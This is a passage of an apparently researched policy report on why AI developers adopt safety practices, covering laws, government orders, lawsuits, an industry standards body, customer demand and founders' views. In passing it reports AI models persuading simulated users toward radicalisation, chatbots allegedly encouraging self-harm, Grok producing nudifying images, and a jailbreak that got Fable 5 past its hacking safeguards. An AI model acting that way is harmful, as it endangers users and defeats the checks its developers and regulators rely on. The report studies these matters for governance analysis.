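These percentages describe the record but do not reliably show what causes adoption. Developers that copy one another are not independent observations. The practices are also linked, because the Seoul commitments require a framework, a framework requires tests, and the results can require safeguards. The four practices that all five American companies share may therefore come largely from one early decision. Because so few separate decisions produced the 15 adoption rates, a correlation of −0.35 could arise by chance even more easily than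 the shuffling test suggests.

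## Evidence from the timing of laws, government orders and lawsuits

Adoption among the five American developers varied much more by practice than by company, and cost explained little of the difference between practices. The law might explain more. If developers adopt practices because they expect the law to require them, the practices that spread should be the ones that laws require, and they should spread as the legal deadlines approach.

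### Four sets of legal duties

| Law | Adopted | Duties begin | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act in 2024, code in July 2025 | August 2025 | Give the regulator a safety framework and a report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; give staff an anonymous reporting channel |
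| New York's RAISE Act | Late 2025 | January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Staff protections in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit |

The AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies by signing the code, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Developers got two more years to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission's power to impose fines was due to start in August 2026.

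The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that have, with their affiliates, over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies probably include all five American developers. The other four developers may fall below one of the thresholds.

The idea behind the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois took up the same approach, and the Daily Herald reports that the Illinois bill mirrors the other two. Illinois also became the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's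 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

None of these laws requires a particular filter or sets how many jailbreaks a filter must withstand. California's highest fine, $1 million per violation, is 0.4% of the $237 million that the original biology filter would have cost the hypothetical developer in the earlier example. A fine of that size might persuade a company to write a document, but probably not to buy an expensive safeguard. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, which is more than the filter would cost.

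### What developers must publish and what they may keep private

The laws require developers to publish some documents but let them keep very similar ones private. California requires developers to publish their frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. It also requires an internal process through which staff can report dangers anonymously, but developers need not publish their whistleblower policies. The EU code asks developers to include the system prompt and a description of the model's intended behaviour in a report to the regulator, which they need not publish.

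| Practice | What the law requires | American developers that had published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it (California) | 5 of 5 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Publish a summary (California) | 5 of 5 |
| Whistleblower policy | Have an anonymous internal channel (California) | 2 of 5 |
| System prompt | Give it to the regulator (EU code) | 2 of 5 |
| Behaviour specification | Give it to the regulator (EU code) | 2 of 5 |

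The five companies had published everything the law requires and 40% of what it leaves optional, as we would expect if legal duties drive adoption. If cost decided which practices spread, posting a system prompt should be more common than testing a model for dangerous capabilities, which takes far more work.

Google is the clearest example of the difference, because it already had a good whistleblower policy and no law required it to publish it. Anthropic published its own policy sometime between July 2025 and June 2026, when California passed its law and began to apply it. The law may have prompted Anthropic to review its policy, but it doesn't explain why the company made the policy public.

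Outsiders can check whether developers adopted the voluntary practices in this comparison, but not whether they adopted the required ones. Nobody publishes a list of which developers have an anonymous channel, and the reports to the AI Office are confidential. Several developers without a public whistleblower policy appear to have an internal one, but some of these internal policies may be older than the law. It is therefore fairly clear that the voluntary practices did not spread, but only plausible that the required ones did.

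The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will soon provide another test. It requires developers to tell the staff who handle serious risks about their rights, either through a notice at work or in writing once a year. Large developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who anonymously reports a danger. Developers still don't have to show the policy to outsiders. If the internal systems improve in 2027 and the number of public policies stays at two, that would strengthen the case that developers do what the law requires and little more.

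### Practices that came before the laws

The match between laws and practices is weak evidence that the laws caused the practices. All five American developers had published a safety framework before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so the law largely required what they already did. According to the law's own findings, the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

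Lawmakers also dropped or softened some duties before passing the bills. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that made assessments of risks from internal use confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In Illinois, amendments clarified what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information, which addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

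If lawmakers tend to remove the duties that companies resist most, the duties left will be those companies find easiest to accept, in some cases because they are cheap. Cost could then influence both the law and adoption, making the law's effect on adoption look larger than it is.

The dates of some frameworks fit a political deadline better than a legal one. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI published a draft. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise but missed the deadline. The companies also had good reason to expect another attempt at legislation after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

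The laws may have had more influence on what the frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute observed that all five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's update, for example, added risks from using models inside the company, which SB 53 requires a framework to cover. But the institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval. SB 53 requires only that a company describe its internal governance, so a framework can comply without giving anyone that power.

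SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its binding commitments to pause with recommendations for the industry.

Whether a company signed the EU code is a poor guide to whether it has a framework. Mistral signed but had not published a framework by June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, in which case it has broken the promise it made in Seoul but not necessarily its obligations under the code. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, five months after publishing its framework. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

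The legal explanation fits the biology safeguards least well. The AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025. Anthropic had installed its classifiers in May, about ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI followed on 17 July and Google DeepMind on 1 August. California had not yet passed its law. The developers knew that the European rules were coming and may have wanted safeguards ready, but a deadline does not explain why Anthropic protected Opus 4 and not the less capable Sonnet 4.

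### Outside auditors

Auditing changed much faster than the frameworks did. In June 2026, none of the nine developers had reported an independent review of its safety tests. By December, five had agreed to hire outside auditors.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia will hire the auditors by 31 December. By then, each company is also to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The six companies had signed an accord with the White House in September that included four commitments but no dates. They agreed the dates at a later meeting with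 the administration's AI task force.

There is no sign that audits became cheaper between June and December, but the government forced a leading model off the market in June, and Illinois made audits compulsory from 2028. The five developers then promised to hire auditors a year before that requirement begins. This is some of the best evidence that government pressure can spread a practice whose cost has not fallen.

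So far, though, it is evidence only of promises. The accord is voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very limited review.

The Illinois law is stricter. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a company could pass after running weak tests if those were the tests it had promised to run.

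### The orders on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The suspension of Fable 5 was the most direct government intervention of the year. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, on 12 June, three days after the public release, the government barred people who are not US citizens from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone.

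The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that allowed Fable 5 to search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and argued that the model offered attackers no more help than other public models. It still worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

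Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. At the hypothetical $100 million a month used earlier, the suspension would have cost Anthropic about $63 million, or 63 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. California mainly penalises a company that publishes a false or incomplete document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, whereas Anthropic lost sales because someone got past a safeguard it had in place. The threat of a suspension therefore gives a developer a reason to make its safeguards work, while a duty to publish may lead it to adopt them only in name.

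Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of similar worries about hacking. Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Both companies complied but asked for a more predictable process.

A few weeks later, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. The government's orders probably explain little of the gap between these models and those of Google DeepMind and xAI. The government was concerned about hacking, but the two models also resisted attacks in FAR.AI's other four domains, and their developers had started work on safeguards long before the orders. The government also seems to have intervened because these models were unusually good at hacking, which gave their developers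 more reason to protect them even without the orders.

The orders may have had a clearer effect on how the industry measures jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic called for a shared way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale followed in November.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Developers may also adopt a safeguard because they fear paying damages. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, Google and others, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. Several companies introduced protections for minors soon after such suits.

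The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week later and launched them at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use the chatbot, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules to those who seem to be.

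In October 2024, Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, was sued over a 14-year-old's suicide. It added tools for parents in 2025, and that November it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Meta announced parental controls for teenagers' chats with its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

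These protections can be expensive. Character.AI gave up much of its business with one group of users. Estimating age also restricts some adults by mistake. If a service has 100 million adult users and wrongly classifies 1% of them as minors, a million people will face restrictions until they prove their age. The claim that cost decides which practices spread does not predict that OpenAI and Meta would accept such expense and inconvenience within a few weeks of each other, as they did.

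It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lawsuits, because the companies faced new regulation and bad publicity at the same time. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company. Parents also testified in the Senate, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. OpenAI was already planning parental controls when the Raines sued.

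Not every developer faced the same decision. Google already let parents supervise their children's use of Gemini, and Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude's consumer service. Counting which companies added controls after the lawsuits would wrongly suggest that these two had done nothing.

Liability is likely to encourage protections for minors more than safeguards against weapons. A family can show a court the conversations that came before a death. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used, and the damage could far exceed what any company could pay. No lawsuit over such an attack has yet given developers a reason to fear liability for one.

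### A standards body in place of a law

Three developers now plan to write common rules themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the companies' talks on 15 September. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, should test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision.

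The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an AI safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* shows that the talks started before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

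Stan reports that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and went ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled. 李's Chinese-language account of the negotiations, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the order's delay to opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. The plan therefore does not seem to have begun as an attempt to keep the government from regulating, which is often why industries regulate themselves.

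The plan therefore looks more like a substitute for a law than an attempt to prevent one. Companies that already pay for strong safeguards benefit when their rivals have to pay too. But in its first round, the body will probably not assess Meta or many of the developers that release their models' weights, so that round would do little to reduce the business its members could lose to those competitors.

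A private standard could not replace the existing laws either. Illinois lets a developer comply by following equivalent federal laws, regulations or guidance, but not by following a private standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a new federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

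The body could still influence how these laws work. California and Illinois require a developer to explain how its framework takes account of the industry's agreed best practices, and the new body would be well placed to define them. Two of the federal bills rely on independent organisations to check models, and the body plans to certify auditors. Members might therefore help choose the standards that regulators later use to judge them.

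Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable. A $10 million test is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a small company, so large developers can afford to favour standards that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

The companies have not announced how the body would punish a member that breaks its rules. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and the nuclear operators' inspection body could turn to a government regulator. Without a similar way to enforce its rules, the new body could have the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

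## Visibility, customer demand and founders' convictions compared

No law required OpenAI to publish its whistleblower policy in 2024 or xAI to publish its system prompts in 2025, and Anthropic was resisting its own government when it turned down the Pentagon's terms in 2026. The law doesn't explain decisions like these. Developers may adopt practices that outsiders can see, that customers want or that their founders believe in. They may also be responding to what their own models can do.

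### Visible failures and visible gaps

If visibility drives adoption, we would expect developers to adopt practices that outsiders can easily check and neglect hidden ones. OpenAI's and xAI's disclosures seem to fit this pattern, but both followed a public embarrassment.

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose their shares. According to the Future of Life Institute, resignations over safety and the dispute about these agreements led to a campaign in June for a "right to warn" the public. OpenAI published its whistleblower policy that October.

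Someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without permission in February 2025, and the chatbot briefly suppressed unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, the company's founder. After another unauthorised change in May, Grok made racially charged statements. xAI then published its prompts and promised to keep them up to date. Each company had published a document that dealt directly with what had gone wrong.

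A failure can also prompt a repair when only the developer sees it. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation and incitement. Many leading models did so on request, without any jailbreak. FAR.AI gave its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, with some rates falling by more than 50 percentage points.

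The newer models might have improved anyway, and FAR.AI had no comparison group of undisclosed flaws to rule this out. FAR.AI also asks for donations in the same newsletter, so it had a reason to stress its influence. Still, three companies made large improvements soon after seeing the same results, which is decent evidence that showing a developer a specific flaw can help.

A visible failure can change a company's behaviour within months, but a missing document does not seem to have the same effect. Anyone can find out in a few minutes that Google has no public whistleblower policy, and the Future of Life Institute has pointed it out in print. Seven of the nine developers still had no such policy in June 2026. A gap like this harms nobody in particular and is no more newsworthy this month than last. Visible practices therefore spread less reliably than the theories of visibility suggest.

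Even visible failures often change nothing. At least four of the nine developers have had public disputes over how they treated staff who spoke up:

- OpenAI, over its exit agreements.
- Meta, which is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams. Her lawyer says that he cannot promote her book either.
- Google, which faces a British tribunal claim from an AI engineer who says it dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.
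- Alibaba, which in 2021 dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company ignored her complaints.

Of these four developers, only OpenAI has published a whistleblower policy. Anthropic is the only one of the other five to have done so, and it had no comparable scandal. With so few companies, one in four and one in five are practically the same rate. OpenAI may have reacted differently from the other three because its dispute involved AI safety researchers, whom it needed to recruit and keep.

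Failures also do little to spread a practice to rivals, even when they can explain why the company that failed adopted it. After xAI's two incidents, OpenAI, Google and Meta kept their prompts private, although an employee could presumably tamper with theirs too. The exit agreements had slightly more effect on other companies, since Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements in July 2024.

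A company may also fix only what the public has noticed. In January 2026, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X. xAI first blamed its users, then eleven days later said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

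Public grading might work more slowly. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half of them now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

### What business customers and insurers ask for

If customer demand decides which practices spread, developers should adopt those that paying customers insist on and avoid those that drive customers away. Privacy is the best supporting case. All nine developers train their models on at least some customers' conversations by default. But OpenAI does not train on its enterprise customers' business data by default, Google exempts users of Gemini for Google Cloud, and Mistral exempts its enterprise and paid programming services.

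Training data is valuable, so developers give up something of value when they make these exceptions. OpenAI has the same founders, public reputation and models whether its customer is a bank or a student, so comparing the two is useful, and it gives the bank stronger protection. A company with confidential files can refuse to buy without that protection, and may be legally obliged to. Individual users have much less bargaining power. In August 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, whereas before it had generally needed them to opt in.

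Business customers asking for protection against catastrophic misuse are harder to find. The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 came with a list of risks for companies choosing a model. Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop it, with support from about two dozen other firms, including Cisco and CrowdStrike. It covers five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, how the model treats people, and bias.

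Harmful content includes help with weapons, and the index began with harms that these partners considered most serious. So businesses, or at least the firms that sell to them, seem to care whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The list is indirect evidence of what buyers want, because many of the partners sell AI or security products. None of its five areas covers how a developer runs itself, so a buyer could follow the whole list without asking whether the developer has a whistleblower policy or would ever pause development.

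Insurers could in principle demand more, because they pay when something goes wrong, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Excluding these claims doesn't require developers to do anything, although it may make businesses more careful about which model they use. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company instead tests AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance for those that pass. Its customers mostly build products on other companies' models, so it puts only indirect pressure on the nine developers.

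### A watermark that users did not want

Customers can also hold a practice back. By 2024 OpenAI had a way to watermark ChatGPT's text. The Decoder relayed reports that the method was 99.9% effective on long enough passages and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". A worldwide survey for OpenAI had found four-to-one support for a tool to detect AI-written text.

ChatGPT users were less keen. Willison (2024) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of a second survey, from April 2023, in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. This is a rare direct measurement of L, the competitive loss in the adoption rule. If OpenAI had introduced a watermark first, it would have risked losing some of the people who use ChatGPT most for writing, while teachers and readers got most of the benefit.

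OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. Its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says the watermark survived paraphrasing but not translation or rewriting by another model. A user could also remove it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting that character. False alarms were another concern. If a detector wrongly flagged one human-written text in 1,000, a school system that checked a million honest essays would accuse 1,000 students of cheating. These objections are serious enough that OpenAI might have held the watermark back even if its users had liked it.

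The EU's AI Act has since changed what developers do by requiring providers, from August 2026, to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Claude models launched from 2 August carry an invisible watermark wherever Anthropic offers them, and that its older models will get one during a transition period. OpenAI followed in October. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is adding a watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and making it optional for companies that build on its models.

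Among the six developers outside China, the number that watermarked text rose from one in June, Google, to at least three in October. The law had changed, but the technical objections remained. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

OpenAI's decision to limit the watermark to the EU fits the adoption rule well. Inside the EU, rivals must also watermark, so a user who dislikes the watermark gains little by switching. Elsewhere, that user can move to a chatbot without one. The software costs about the same in both places, but OpenAI would lose more users to rivals by watermarking outside the EU.

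Anthropic's decision is harder to explain this way, because it applied the watermark worldwide when only the EU required it. Some people expected this to be expensive. TechRadar's *New models will mark AI-generated content from day one* included a guess that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". Critics also claimed that watermarks make AI writing worse, but Uuk (2026) notes in *The Watermarking Era* that experts rejected this. Anthropic may have thought that its customers would mind less than ChatGPT's, or that running one system everywhere was simpler.

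OpenAI watermarked text after images and audio, an order that fits two explanations. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) shows that it was using SynthID, Google's watermark, on images by May 2026 and on audio by the end of July. Worry about its users would explain this order, because far more people hand in ChatGPT's text as their own work than its pictures. But so would the reason OpenAI gave in 2024, when it said it was starting with images and sound because they were more dangerous.

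### The Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon, a large customer, wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic was willing to do military work. It had offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 and built a special version that refused fewer requests involving classified material. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI worth up to $200 million each.

The Pentagon then asked for a contract that allowed any lawful use. On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei publicly refused, insisting on limits that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company, and told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response. The National Security Agency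 was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

Customer demand does not explain why Anthropic kept its limits, since refusing put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and possibly sales to other parts of the government. It does fit what OpenAI did, which was to announce an agreement with the Pentagon for its classified networks two days after Amodei's statement.

But OpenAI then added a limit that the customer had not asked for. Critics said the agreement could allow mass surveillance, and within days OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is another case of a visible failure leading to a specific fix. The clause also brought OpenAI closer to one of Anthropic's two limits, although it may still allow surveillance that the government describes as incidental.

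Conviction seems the most natural explanation of Anthropic's refusal, but its public stand may also have helped the company with recruits and other customers. Amodei also argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, which is a practical reason as well as a moral one.

### What founders say and what their companies do

If founders' convictions matter most, developers with worried leaders should adopt more practices than developers with relaxed ones. The table compares leaders' public statements, collected by the Future of Life Institute, with their companies' positions in the institute's index and the share of the fifteen practices tallied earlier that each company has adopted. It omits the leaders of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who have said too little publicly.

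| Developer | Leader's public view of extreme risk | Index rank | Share of practices adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: roughly a 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome | 1 | 73% |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: very worried in 2015, more optimistic since | 2 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: as serious as climate change | 3 | 60% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: deceptive AI is a longer-term, theoretical risk | 4 | 47% |
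| Z.ai | Peng Zhang: signed the call to prohibit superintelligence | 5 | 9% |
| xAI | Elon Musk: a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | 7 | 33% |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch: warnings are often "distraction tactics" | 9 | 7% |

Anthropic and Mistral, at the two ends of the table, fit the prediction well. Mensch has also called the pursuit of human-level AI a pseudo-religious endeavour. The index gives companies some credit for talking about extreme risks, which makes its ranking slightly circular. The share of practices adopted doesn't have this problem and also puts Anthropic first and Mistral last of the seven.

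In the middle of the table, founders' stated concern about AI often doesn't match how many safety practices their companies have adopted. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, supported California's stricter safety bill ten years later, and told a jury in 2026 that AI could kill everyone. Yet the institute's reviewers gave his company, xAI, a failing grade and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Zhang signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but Z.ai has adopted almost none of the practices. Zuckerberg has sounded much less worried than Musk or Zhang, but Meta has adopted more of the practices than either xAI or Z.ai.

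Changes within one company are a better test of whether founders' convictions matter, because its nationality and main business stay much the same. The clearest example is Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in early 2026, just as Amodei's warnings became sharper. In November the same leaders delayed a training run. Someone who takes the danger seriously could defend both decisions, since a short delay costs far less than an open-ended pause. Conviction is therefore a poor guide to which practices a company will keep.

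OpenAI's practices and statements moved in opposite directions. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license AI developers. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. During those two years OpenAI published its whistleblower policy and behaviour specification, and soon afterwards it installed its biology safeguards.

Google DeepMind changed its position on weapons while its co-founder Demis Hassabis was still in charge. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. In 2025 Google deleted its public list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change, citing a more complex geopolitical landscape and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

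Google had made that list because of its employees' convictions, not its founders'. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published the list. When staff protested in 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel, Google dismissed more than 50 of them and kept the contract. Employees' convictions probably influence a company more when it fears losing the employees.

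Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, while Zuckerberg remained chief executive. Its grade improved only from D to D+, and xAI's fall accounts for one of the two places. Meta's AI leadership also changed. Alexandr Wang, who had written that rogue actors could use superintelligence to engineer bioweapons, became chief AI officer in 2025, and Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of such fears, left that November. Meta's improvement therefore counts against the importance of the chief executive's convictions, but not necessarily against the importance of those held by the leaders below him.

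Leaders' statements are also an imperfect measure of their beliefs. Leaders give up little by warning about AI, and the warnings may even advertise how powerful their company's models are. Judging leaders' convictions by what their companies do would avoid this problem, but it would be circular, because adopting a practice would count as evidence of the conviction that is supposed to explain it.

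### Need created by capability

A developer may adopt a safeguard because its own model has become dangerous, whatever the public, its customers or its founders think. The best evidence is Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4. Both models had the same founders and company reputation behind them, and probably many of the same customers, so capability and cost are the most likely reasons for the difference.

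The biology safeguards fit this explanation better than the other three. No publicly known attack had embarrassed the developers into installing them. Customers had little reason to want a filter that sometimes refuses harmless questions. The leaders of the five companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, but each company had a model that it thought might help someone make a weapon or that it could not show to be safe.

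Capability explains other practices less well. A company has reason to publish a whistleblower policy or a system prompt even if its models aren't dangerous. The promises to pause became weaker as models became more capable, though they should have become stronger if companies were responding to greater need.

Capability and conviction are also hard to separate. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction. Their companies had adopted 30 of the 45 tallied practices open to them (67%), compared with 14 of 78 (18%) for the other six developers. Convictions could explain this gap, but so could a greater need for safety practices, because the same three companies make the most capable models. Their models may also be more capable partly because people who expected AI to become very powerful, and therefore dangerous,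 started early.

### How the explanations fare on the main cases

In the grid below, "fits" means the explanation predicts what happened, and "conflicts" means it predicts something else. A dash means it makes no clear prediction. The last column lists explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart, including some that are not in the grid.

| Case | Visible failure | Customer demand | Founders' convictions | Need from capability | Cannot be told apart |
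|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its whistleblower policy | Fits | – | – | – | Public embarrassment and pressure from staff |
| xAI publishes its system prompts | Fits | – | – | – | Public embarrassment and users' complaints |
| Models make fewer harmful persuasion attempts | Fits | – | – | – | FAR.AI's disclosure and general progress |
| Seven developers publish no whistleblower policy | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | – | Lack of demand and fear of losing control |
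| Five developers adopt biology safeguards | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Capability and copying |
| Developers do not train on business customers' data | – | Fits | – | – | Customer demand and confidentiality rules |
| OpenAI holds back its text watermark until 2026 | – | Fits | – | – | Users' dislike and technical doubts |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | – | Conflicts | Fits | – | Conviction and reputation |
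| Four developers weaken promises to pause | – | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Customer demand and direct cost |
| Meta improves under the same chief executive | – | – | Conflicts | Fits | Capability, expected laws and new AI leadership |
| xAI fails despite its founder's warnings | Conflicts | – | Conflicts | Conflicts | – |
| Mistral ranks last | – | Fits | Fits | Fits | Demand, conviction and capability |

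Every explanation conflicts with at least two cases. Customer demand fits the most cases, five, but the count means little because the cases are not a random sample. In four of those five, developers left a practice out, held it back or weakened it. Customer demand therefore better explains why practices fail to spread than why they succeed. The only costly practice it helps to explain is keeping business customers' data out of training, which benefits the customers themselves.

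Visible failures explain two documents and one specific repair, all at companies that had just learned of a problem. Capability explains the most expensive safeguard in the grid. The explanation based on founders' convictions conflicts with the evidence most often, but it also best explains Anthropic's refusal, one of the most costly decisions.

Mistral may have come last because its chief executive dismisses warnings about extreme risks, because its models are less capable than the leaders' models, or because it sells to businesses that want to set their own controls. One company's record can't show which of these mattered. A developer with a similarly sceptical leader and a model as capable as Claude would help to separate the effect of conviction from that of capability, but none of the nine fits. Meta comes closest. It adopted biology safeguards when it judged that Muse Spark needed them,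 although by then Wang was running its AI work.
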